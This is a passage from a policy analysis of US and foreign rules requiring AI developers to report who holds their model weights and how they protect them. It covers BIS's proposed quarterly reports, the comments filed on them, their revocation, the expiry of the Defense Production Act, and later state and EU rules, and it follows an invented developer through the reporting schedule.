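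In the memorandum, Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, the main contact for developers and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The institute also had to send the President a yearly summary of the safety assessments it had carried out or others had shared with it. BIS and the institute were both part of Commerce, so BIS might have contributed the test results that companies had reported in January, but Biden did not instruct it to.

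Officials may have drawn on the survey when drafting the memorandum's public text or its classified annex, which covers adversaries' use of AI among other subjects. Biden's public statement that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain" American AI advances does not help establish whether officials used the survey, because it is a judgment about the attackers, and the survey asked companies about their own models and defenses.

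## The proposed quarterly reports, step by step

The January survey gave BIS a single set of answers, which would become outdated. On 9 September 2024, BIS announced a plan to collect the same kind of information every quarter. Two days later, it published the proposed rule in the Federal Register. The rule would add section 702.7 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, alongside BIS's regulations on ordinary industry surveys.

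### From the first email to the question about weights

A developer would have had to act if it was conducting a training run above the compute threshold or planned to conduct one within six months. The same went for anyone who was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large enough computing cluster, or planned to. BIS called these "applicable activities", and it laid out the procedure in a fixed order:

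1. The company emails BIS a notification by the next quarterly date (15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January), listing the applicable activities it plans for the following six months.
2. BIS sends back questions. It set itself no deadline for this.
3. The company answers every question within 30 calendar days of receiving them.
4. If the notification or an answer is incomplete, BIS tells the company, which has 14 calendar days to send a corrected version. BIS can repeat this step until nothing is missing.
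5. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven calendar days. It can ask for more time, an option BIS did not mention for the other deadlines.
6. Once the company has no applicable activities left, it emails a statement to that effect on each of the next seven quarterly dates. After that it can stay silent until it has something new to report.

Weights first come up at step 2, in the questions BIS sends to the company. In the opening email, the company tells BIS that it plans a large run or a cluster, but not who holds its models. BIS listed four topics that its questions had to cover, and weights were the second, between training activities and test results. A company with no such plans to report would never have received the question about weights. That could include a developer that already had a dangerous model on its servers but planned no further run of that size and had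 no new cluster on the way.

BIS also planned to wait until a company had notified it before sending instructions on the format of the answers. A first-time respondent would then have had 30 days to trace every copy of its weights, including old checkpoints and copies on partners' machines, unless it had anticipated the questions and started early.

### A run planned for September

Larkfield, the invented developer with two clouds, plans to train a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, starting on 1 September and finishing 100 days later. It has never notified BIS. On 15 January it only has to look ahead to 15 July, so the September run first becomes reportable on 15 April. In the table, the dates of BIS's actions are made up, and the company's deadlines follow from the proposed rule.

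| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April | Larkfield emails its first notification, covering plans up to 15 October |
| 25 April | BIS sends its questions, including the one on weights |
| 25 May | Larkfield's answers are due |
| 1 June | BIS tells Larkfield that one answer is incomplete |
| 15 June | The corrected answer is due |
| 20 June | BIS asks for a clarification |
| 27 June | The clarification is due |
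| 15 July | Larkfield sends its second notification, and BIS sends more questions |
| 1 September | Training starts |
| 15 October | Larkfield sends its third notification, with the run under way |
| 25 October | BIS sends its third set of questions |
| 24 November | Larkfield's answers are due |
| 10 December | Training ends |

The first round takes 73 days, and the second notification is due 18 days after it closes. BIS could have moved faster or asked for less, but a company with one large training run a year would have spent much of that year on the reporting process.

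In May, Larkfield can describe how it protects any older models that meet BIS's definition, but it has no new weights to report on, and it still has none in the summer round. Only the answers due on 24 November could cover the new model, which by then exists as a series of checkpoints.

The schedule works less well if Larkfield decides late. If it decides on 20 July to start a training run on 1 September, the next notification date is 15 October, more than six weeks into the run. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips could take as little as 33 days and finish by 4 October, so BIS might first learn of such a model after someone could already have stolen it.

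### Where the introduction and the rule disagree

When Larkfield sends its email on 15 January, its run has been over for five weeks. BIS gave two different accounts of what that email should contain. Under the text of the rule, a notification identifies activities planned for the next six months. BIS's example in that text, a notice due on 15 April, covers only plans up to 15 October. But in the rule's introduction (the preamble), BIS wrote that companies would report activities that occurred during the quarter as well as planned ones.

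Under the first reading, Larkfield has nothing to report if it plans no other run. It sends the first of its seven affirmations, and BIS asks no questions, so the finished weights are never discussed. Under the second, Larkfield reports the completed run and spends part of the winter answering questions about where the weights are. Chaudhry read the proposal the second way. CCIA summarized it the first way, as a duty to report current development or plans for the next six months. A lawyer would normally give the rule's text more weight than the preamble. BIS might have argued that a company "engages in" a training run if it did so at any point in the quarter, but adding one phrase to the rule would have removed the ambiguity.

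The affirmations also differ between the two accounts, since a company affirms in the preamble that it has no additions, updates or changes to the information in its last report, but in the rule only that it has no applicable activities. If Larkfield licensed its model to a third cloud provider in March, the new copy would change the information it had given BIS but would not be an applicable activity. For a run in 2025, the seven affirmations would fall between January 2026 and July 2027. Under the text of the rule, the company could move its weights anywhere during that time without telling BIS.

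BIS's promise that companies need to report only changes since the January survey also appears just in the preamble, though BIS could have kept it by adjusting its questions. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, noted in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that BIS named four areas of safety testing in the preamble, including biological weapons and self-replication, but left them out of the rule. METR also disliked a phrase about measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests", since a higher score is worse on a test of how much a model helps with biological weapons.

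The fourth reporting subject is other information on safety, reliability or national security. BIS attributed it to the executive order, which does not contain it. Somebody probably added this item late, because BIS put an "and" before the third item, as if the list ended there, and wrote a paragraph later that cluster owners who develop such models are also subject to "obligations 1–3". The addition had little practical effect, since BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics anyway, but BIS's position would have been stronger if it had presented the addition as its own choice under section 705.

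### Five thousand hours

Three business groups, CCIA, SIIA (2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents by 15 companies, the top of BIS's range, and called the resulting 333 hours each too low. That figure is the lowest average the estimate allows, since five respondents would average 1,000 hours each, but the U.S. Chamber treated it as the most BIS expected any company to spend. BIS also did not explain whether "new" respondents included the companies that had answered in January. If it excluded them, dividing by 15 would be wrong.

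Still, 333 hours a year is about 83 hours a quarter, or two weeks' work for one person, and one person probably couldn't do this job in two weeks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and listed the people a company would have to involve: those who run the computing infrastructure, those who build the models, those who test them, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, and lawyers for all of them. The weights item would also require security staff and whoever manages the contracts with cloud partners. None of the three groups gave its own estimate, so nobody can tell from their letters how far off BIS was.

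The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argues that compliance would cost very little compared with developing large models or running large clusters. Even if BIS's estimate of the hours required were ten times too low and an hour of expert time cost $200, the whole industry would spend $10 million a year, or about $670,000 for each of 15 companies. A cluster large enough to report cost at least $2.4 billion. The stronger objection is that the few engineers who know exactly how a company guards its weights would have to leave that work to write the report.

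SIIA also worried about start-ups. The compute threshold would have exempted nearly all of them, but a start-up with enough money to cross it might have very few people to answer the questions.

Apart from the changes that Bullock says OpenAI and Anthropic requested, most of what the public knows about companies' views comes from groups like these. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts published models, also filed a comment. BIS let commenters submit a confidential version with a public one, so a developer could describe its security arrangements without revealing them to rivals.

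### Quarterly, yearly or at once

BIS defended the quarterly schedule as frequent enough to be timely and regular enough for companies to plan around. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and pointed out that BIS would have to read everything it collected each quarter.

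Each notification covers the next six months, so quarterly reports have overlapping windows, and BIS normally hears about each planned run twice before it starts. An annual report sent each April would leave October to April uncovered. If Larkfield decided in June to start a run in November, BIS would not hear about it until the following spring. To cover the whole year with annual reports, BIS would have had to ask for plans a full year out, when companies are mostly guessing. Reports every six months would cover the whole year without overlap, but BIS would miss a run that a company decided on just after one report and finished before the next.

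The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought quarterly notices generally appropriate and anything less often than every six months insufficient. It proposed tying the interval to the typical length of a large training run. BIS's quarterly interval fits that measure, since Epoch AI puts the typical length at about 100 days. MIRI expected that the interval might have to shrink later, as developers improved models more through shorter training after the main run and through extra computing while a model is in use.

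Several groups thought quarterly reports were too slow. MIRI wanted a company that unexpectedly decided on a reportable run to tell BIS within about a business week, partly so that no developer could gain by starting a risky run just after filing. Palisade Research proposed a five-day deadline for reporting a sudden gain in ability with immediate consequences for national defense. IAPS wanted BIS to be able to request reports outside the schedule. All three were mainly concerned with training runs or breakthroughs. None of their examples covered a developer giving a new partner a copy of its weights the day after filing a quarterly report, although that transfer might change the risk of theft more than another month of training would.

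On model weights, the two camps were closer than it appears from their letters. CCIA proposed that a company that had already reported an activity, and had seen no developments since, should simply affirm that it was continuing. Chaudhry wanted the first report to cover all of a company's security measures and past activities to date, and each later report to cover changes. Together, these proposals would give BIS one full description of a company's defenses, then a short email whenever something changed. The two sides would still disagree about how quickly the company had to send that email, but a one-week deadline for reporting a new copy of the weights seems reasonable.

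### What counts as a plan, and what BIS could ask

Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked when a project becomes "planned". A start-up may describe a training run to investors before it has the money to buy chips. Requiring it to notify BIS would produce many reports of runs that might never happen, but exempting it would let companies delay notification by calling their plans preliminary. BIS could have picked an event that leaves a record, such as a signed contract for computing power or a budget approved by the board. With a contract, the cloud provider would also have a copy.

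Mozilla also raised the case of an American programmer who contributes in their spare time to an open-source model that later crosses the threshold. The programmer may not know who started the project, where that person lives or what comes next. The rule applies to someone "conducting" a training run, which does not naturally describe a volunteer who once fixed some code. But BIS had extended the duty to individuals, and a volunteer without a lawyer might quit the project rather than rely on that wording. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) had doubts about asking such projects who owns their weights and wanted BIS to adjust the reports for open-source models. An express exemption for people who neither control the training run nor pay for it would have resolved most of these problems.

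The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter. Under the rule's text it probably did not, because the applicable activity is acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, which a company normally does once. MIRI noticed that none of BIS's four topics dealt with clusters. Biden had ordered owners to report a cluster's location and total computing power, yet BIS's list mentioned neither. BIS could still ask about them because the list was open-ended, but MIRI sensibly wanted a fifth topic on the location, capability, use and security of clusters.

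That open-endedness worried the companies, because they would have been committing to answer questions that BIS had not written yet. SIIA asked BIS to collect only what it needed for national defense, and warned that excess material would make the rest less useful. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, also wanted a clearer list of the required information.

Some of the rule's supporters wanted the questions to go further. MIRI proposed asking developers for their internal forecasts of what AI would be able to do, for unpublished breakthroughs in training, for the names of those who could order an emergency shutdown, and for details of recently departed employees, especially those who had access to sensitive information. Palisade Research also wanted forecasts, along with quarterly interviews of employees whom BIS would pick from a staff roster. Chaudhry asked for all the raw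 data from safety tests, including results the testers had discarded as outliers, and anonymized profiles of the testers showing their expertise and conflicts of interest. He wanted the raw data because an average can hide the one attempt in a thousand that produced a workable recipe for a weapon, though the data would also have contained that recipe.

More specific questions about weights would probably have reduced the work. METR suggested a checklist based on RAND's five security levels, on which each company would mark the measures it had and had not adopted, with a description. BIS could then have compared companies, and a company could not have hidden a missing measure behind a general phrase. MIRI proposed questions about access controls for weights, how a company divides sensitive information among its teams, background checks, steps to stop staff from taking technology to foreign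 organizations, and recent break-ins and near misses. Several of these would have closed the gap that the order's wording left on insiders. The question about break-ins would have been the first part of the scheme that clearly required a company to report the theft of its weights, though possibly months after the event.

Palisade Research proposed that every company fill in a short summary form for readers without technical training, covering the points most important for defense. The form could have included one sentence on how many organizations held a working copy of each model.

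### Sending the answers

The proposed rule gave an ordinary email address for notifications and affirmations, but it did not commit BIS to using email for the answers about weights. BIS reserved the right to prescribe the "form and manner" of those answers later, so the commenters were objecting partly to a plan it had not announced. Still, a notification alone is sensitive, because anyone who reads it learns which company will start a very large training run in the next six months.

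METR suggested that BIS publish a public encryption key for the mailbox. Companies would use it to scramble their messages, and only someone with the matching private key, which BIS would keep secret, could unscramble them. But an attacker who tricked a company into using a false key could read its messages, so companies would need an independent way to check the key. An attacker who took over the BIS computer holding the private key could read everything. METR therefore also asked for strict access controls and automated defenses against phishing, the fake messages that trick staff into giving up their passwords.

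The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA pointed to an existing portal run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, where software makers attest that they develop their products securely. SIIA also wanted BIS to keep the answers in an isolated system that made it difficult to copy data out. For detailed answers about weights, a portal is better than encrypted email because the documents never reach an inbox where someone might forward or print them. Email would have been adequate for the one-line affirmations.

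Palisade Research recommended that employees of AI companies use the same BIS mailbox to report that their employer's answers were misleading. It wanted these reports to be anonymous if possible, and wanted companies to confirm that no one would be punished under their non-disclosure agreements for using the mailbox. A web form would protect anonymity better than an ordinary mailbox, since an email shows its sender unless the sender takes steps to hide their identity.

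### Requests from the public

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce joined CCIA and SIIA in asking that the reports be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The confidentiality rule in section 705 already gave the companies most of this protection. A more explicit sentence would have done no harm, but it would have added little. An agency cannot create an exemption by writing a rule, because exemptions come from Congress. One of them covers records that another law requires an agency to keep secret.

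Mozilla, by contrast, wanted BIS to ask about training data and about tests for bias and other concrete harms, to promote transparency and accountability. BIS could have asked, at some risk of straying from national defense, but section 705 would have kept the answers confidential, so the public would have learned nothing from them.

### One file on every developer's defenses

The quarterly reports might have let a spy learn how several companies guarded their model weights through one successful intrusion at the Commerce Department, rather than by studying each company separately. The intruder would have found out which organizations held a copy of the weights and how each copy was protected, and the quarterly schedule would have kept that information current. A completed version of METR's checklist would have been especially useful to a thief, because it would have listed the measures each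 company had not adopted.

BIS had asked for advice on storing companies' answers, but in the rule it set deadlines for the companies and no security requirements for its own systems. CCIA asked BIS to set out its security arrangements in the rule and to collect less information.

MIRI also called a leak of the data "a large security liability" to the data centers, but it did not accept the data's sensitivity as a reason to collect too little. It proposed sorting the answers into three tiers. The highest would contain the locations of weights, the details of cybersecurity measures and secret training methods. The middle tier would contain test results, which BIS could share with bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, and the lowest would contain harmless general information.

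The tiers make sense, but MIRI itself noted that BIS needed security experts to judge what the companies told it. Many of those experts work in other agencies, and they would most need to see the most tightly held answers. IAPS proposed clear criteria for when and with whom BIS could share a report. It also made the more ambitious proposal that BIS act as a clearing house, sorting safety and security reports and passing them on. METR wanted published guidelines on sharing inside and outside the government. Mozilla wanted warnings about threats and vulnerabilities to reach AI companies and open-source projects as well. A warning drawn from one company's report could help the others, provided BIS removed anything that identified the company, which is difficult when there are at most 15.

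BIS could also have collected less detail and relied more on inspections. A company could have reported only who holds its weights and which RAND level it claims to meet, and kept the network diagrams, access lists and logs on its own premises. Section 705 lets officials inspect a company's records there, so specialists could have checked the claim without removing the evidence. This would have kept the details most useful to a thief off government computers, but BIS would have had to send qualified people to every developer, in some cases more than once a year.

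## What the revocation ended and which rules ask about weights now

When Trump revoked the 2023 order, BIS held one set of answers about model weights and had proposed a rule to collect new answers every quarter. The revocation withdrew the President's instruction behind both but did not repeal the law that had let BIS ask. Several later rules deal with weights in other ways.

### Two orders in one week

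Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and the Trump administration gave only general reasons for it. In the opening section, Trump accused his predecessor of embedding "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government. He began with diversity programs and the border, and the section contains no argument about AI.

That came three days later in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Trump wrote that he was removing AI policies that held back American innovation, and that AI systems should be free of ideological bias. He made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The White House also called the 2023 order's requirements for companies unnecessarily burdensome.

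The complaint about ideology has little to do with section 4.2, because asking who holds model weights and how they protect them is hardly ideological. The complaint about burden does apply, although BIS had expected the quarterly reports to take companies little time.

In Executive Order 14179, Trump also told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review, with the agencies, everything officials had done under the 2023 order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, or propose to do so. The BIS proposal fell within that review.

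Trump formally reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter of 17 March 2025, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He cited the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which concern the part of the 2023 order about foreign customers of cloud providers. Ending the reports from developers, which rested on the Defense Production Act, did not require such a letter.

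### What the revocation left in place

An executive order is mainly an instruction from the President to his own officials. After Trump revoked this one, the Secretary of Commerce no longer had to collect reports on weights, and developers had no continuing duty to supply them. Section 705 of the DPA survived because it is a statute, which only Congress can repeal. Obama's 2012 order delegating DPA powers to the departments and the BIS regulations on surveys also remained in force.

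BIS could therefore still send AI developers a questionnaire that asks who holds their weights. As with its other surveys, it would need a request from another agency or a senior official, and the DPA would have to be in force at the time. The main obstacle is the policy in Executive Order 14179, which an administration can change without Congress.

BIS still surveys other industries. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Defense Department would survey about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back additive manufacturing (3D printing) in the defense industry.

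The answers from January 2024 also kept their legal protection, because the duty of confidentiality comes from section 705 and not from the 2023 order. An official who leaked a developer's description of its defenses would face the same penalties as before. The revocation did not require BIS to return or destroy the answers, and BIS does not appear to have announced what it did with them.

The answers have lost some of their value since then. Developers have replaced most of the models they had in early 2024, so the list of who held copies now matters little. A description of a building, or of how a company manages its encryption keys, could stay accurate for much longer, and an intruder would still find it useful.

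### The unfinished proposal

A proposed rule is not binding until the agency publishes a final version, so BIS had no quarterly reporting requirement to cancel. The comment period closed a little over three months before Trump took office, and BIS did not finish the rule in that time.

BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn its September 2024 proposal. In February 2026, *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a page on the rulemaking website FR Tracker, listed the proposal as the only document in its docket. This is limited evidence, because the docket number appears to contain a date, 5 September 2024, and BIS would probably have given a later notice a new number. The site's separate page on the proposal, which carries the more permanent identifier 0694-AJ55, did not link it to a final rule either.

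An agency can leave a proposed rule pending for years, but finishing the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would be a poor way for a later administration to require these reports, because the proposal was based on the revoked 2023 order. Its summary describes the reports as requirements "under" the order. BIS also took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the order and explained the rule as a way of carrying out section 4.2(a).

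Section 705 could still support such a rule, but BIS would have to explain why it wanted the reports without the President's instruction. It would also be relying on comments from October 2024, when few if any models had passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A court might ask whether companies had a fair chance to comment on what had become a different scheme. BIS would do better to start again with a new proposal, so formally withdrawing the old one would change little in practice.

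### A power with an expiry date

Most of the DPA, including section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that stay in force regardless, including the one that authorizes reviews of foreign takeovers, and section 705 is not among them.

Congress has renewed the act in short steps since the 2023 order ended:

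- The DPA expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not renew it until November.
- The November law extended it to 30 January 2026.
- In December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the annual defense authorization act moved the date to 30 September 2026.
- In early September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap spending law that carried the act to 11 December 2026.

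The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated 2 August, would replace 30 September with 11 December in the DPA's expiry clause. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities that the signed law extended. It dates the signing to 3 September, while the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives 2 September. On 29 October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date for the stopgap law and several other authorizations. Together, these sources indicate that Section 705 was still in force in late 2026 and had only weeks left before it expired.

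If BIS had adopted the quarterly reports, developers' notifications would have been due on 15 October 2025, when the statute that let BIS demand them had lapsed. A company could have skipped that notification and argued that nobody had the power to require it. BIS's power to require the notification due on 15 January 2027 would likewise depend on whether Congress acted by 11 December.

Section 705 also contains the confidentiality rule, so it is unclear how far that rule protected the stored survey answers during the lapse. The Trade Secrets Act, which has no expiry date, still protected the companies by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authorization, business secrets they learn in their work. The Freedom of Information Act separately exempts confidential commercial information from its disclosure requirements.

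#### The bill to renew it until 2031

In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal of the Defense Production Act. The bill would extend the act to 30 September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to give information from $10,000 to $100,000, with the same increase for officials who break the confidentiality rule. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

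The bill would also stop the President from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. This could affect some of the ideas commenters offered BIS in 2024, such as collecting details of departed employees. The government could probably still ask for a list of job titles with access to the weights, but probably not for background-check results for named people.

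Critics of the 2023 order had complained that Biden was using an emergency law without an emergency. The committee's bill would address that complaint for the DPA's best-known power, which lets the government put its own orders first. A president could use that power only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes no such condition for the power to collect information, so BIS could still survey an industry without an emergency.

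It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to analyze how new technologies, including AI, affect activities essential to national defense. BIS had used much the same argument to justify asking AI developers for information.

### A license to send weights abroad

Five days before Biden left office, BIS took a different approach to weights and restricted where companies could send them. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025 and usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned exports of advanced chips. It also added the weights of the most capable closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) to the list of goods and technology that need an export license.

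Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's analysis, calls these restrictions the first of their kind and notes that BIS again used training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the 2023 order.

To send controlled weights to a data center abroad, a developer would have needed an export license beforehand. It would have had to apply, identify the recipient and wait for an answer from BIS, which could refuse or attach conditions. Under the weights item, the developer could send a copy to anyone and report it afterwards. A willful violation of export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, compared with one year and $10,000 under section 705.

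But licensing would have given officials a much narrower view. Developers would not normally have needed a license to keep a copy on another American company's servers in the United States or an old checkpoint on a researcher's workstation. BIS would have had no general description of how a developer protected the weights it kept in the country. License applications also would not have revealed theft by a foreign intelligence service, although the control would have given prosecutors another charge against anyone who helped.

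The provisions on chips came closer to setting a security standard. BIS capped chip imports for a middle group that included most countries. According to Jenner & Block, a cloud provider could get a higher cap if it met robust security standards and accepted strict reporting rules. BIS could set those conditions because it controlled the cap, whereas under section 705 it had nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

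#### Abandoned but not repealed

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the first requirements, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, much as Trump had argued about the 2023 order. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), another law firm's note, adds that the administration thought the rule would damage relations with other countries. Neither objection was specifically about weights.

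The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it, that a formal notice would follow in the Federal Register, and that a replacement would come later. After a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, the law firm Pillsbury later concluded that the rule "remains codified and legally in effect" and advised exporters of the covered weights to keep checking whether their transactions needed a license.

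BIS tried at least once to tidy this up. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes a spring 2025 federal regulatory agenda in which BIS planned to rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule and write a "more streamlined framework". BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that, on the same day, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. The draft, which an administration official called preliminary, was almost certainly the same document as the final rule.

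A developer that sent closed weights above the threshold to a foreign partner without a license in 2026 may thus have broken a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. A later administration might decide to enforce it. Pillsbury suggests that companies judge their exposure by the risk of each transaction. For its most valuable models, a careful company would keep a record of every transfer abroad, which is part of what the weights item had required.

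### Voluntary review of new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares some of the order's tasks to those in the 2023 order. The new order differs in that the government asks to examine the model itself before release, and developers may decline.

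Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, sets out how the review is supposed to work:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
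4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners for early access, with the aim of strengthening the defense of critical infrastructure.

Unlike the 2023 scheme, the review does not depend on how much computing power went into training, but it gives the government no early notice of training runs. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot easily work out which models should have qualified.

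The review provisions in Trump's order do not cover who else holds a copy of the weights or how the developer protects them. The order does protect the developer's model while officials examine it, by making the government's access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. Officials could presumably ask about a developer's own defenses during the 30 days. The order does not specify whether the government would receive a copy of the weights, and so become another holder, or only use the model through an interface.

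Participation is voluntary, and nothing in that part of Trump's order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service warns that gaps could open if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. In 2024, commenters raised the same problem about the quarterly reports.

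The framework was due by 1 August 2026. It was still not public on 13 October, according to Conner's 2026 article for Lawfare on what remains unsettled about the review. The open questions he lists include which models the framework covers and even who has access to it. In his title he calls the review a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that he thinks a voluntary system can work like a compulsory one. A company that sells to the government, or fears a harsher response later, may not feel free to refuse.

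The administration had already gone further at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to cooperate. Suspending access stops customers from using a model, but it does not show officials where copies of the weights are or make those copies harder to steal.

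#### Help with security, and the White House accord

Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which relates more closely to weight theft. According to the Congressional Research Service, he directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI technologies. This could include sharing information, testing defenses together and giving technical support.

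Here the government offers help but does not require answers. A company's engineer may speak more openly to an NSA specialist who can fix a problem than to a Commerce official collecting a required report. The specialist can also better judge the answers. But a company with weak security can stay away, and nobody has a list of companies that would show who is missing. Voluntary help and compulsory reports would have worked well together, since the reports could have shown the NSA where to start.

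On 29 September 2026, as AP reported, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable. The auditor could well examine who has access to a company's weights, and might learn more than BIS would have from a written answer. But accounts of the accord do not describe a specific duty to examine weights, and the auditor works for the company, not the government.

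### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

The mandatory rules on weights now come from outside the federal government. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages the worst risks. The framework must cover how the developer uses cybersecurity practices to secure *unreleased* model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

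The California law improves on the weights item in Biden's order by clearly covering employees, through its reference to internal parties, and by covering the altering of weights as well as copying. Biden's wording had left it uncertain whether employees were covered. A company must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can choose modest measures as long as it describes and follows them.

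Publication also limits what companies disclose. A company may remove details to protect its trade secrets or security, and it has good reason to remove the details an expert would need. BIS could ask for more because it had promised confidentiality.

California separately requires companies to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and quietly used them, the company would probably not have to report it under that category.

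New York's legislature was stricter in the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. That version counted the theft or escape of model weights as a safety incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, and gave developers 72 hours to report it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

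The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets an actual standard of protection, though a vague one. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In the recitals, which explain the act's purpose, lawmakers mention model theft and suggest securing the weights.

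A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details and gives companies that sign it a recognized way to show that they are complying. Signatories agree to keep an internal register of the devices and places where they store unreleased weights, nearly the same inventory that the weights item called for. They also agree to describe their security measures to the European Commission's AI Office and to report any serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The Commission has been able to impose fines under these parts of the act since August 2026.

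The company keeps the register, so the AI Office would have to ask for it. The office can request information from a provider whether or not the provider has signed the code.

### The rules side by side

The table compares what each instrument asks about weights. "Holders" means the organizations or machines that have a copy.

| Instrument | Mandatory? | Who receives the information | Asks about holders? | Asks about protection? | Status in late 2026 |
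|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights item, 2023 order | Yes | BIS | Yes | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| Quarterly reports proposed by BIS | Would have been | BIS | Yes | Yes | Never final, no known withdrawal |
| Export control on closed weights | Yes, on paper | BIS | Only recipients abroad | Not for copies kept at home | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 review | No | NSA and other agencies | Not in the order | Not in the order | Framework unpublished in October |
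| White House accord | No | Outside auditor, board committee | Not specifically, as reported | Through general internal controls | Signed September 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | The public; state emergency office for incidents | No | Yes, for unreleased weights | In effect since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act yes, code no | AI Office | Internal register under the code | Yes | Fines possible since August 2026 |

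To see how these rules would work together, suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with two clouds, earns $600 million a year, trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access in Europe, where it has signed the code. In California it publishes a few paragraphs on encryption and access limits, which do not have to mention that Cloud B holds a working copy and controls the key.

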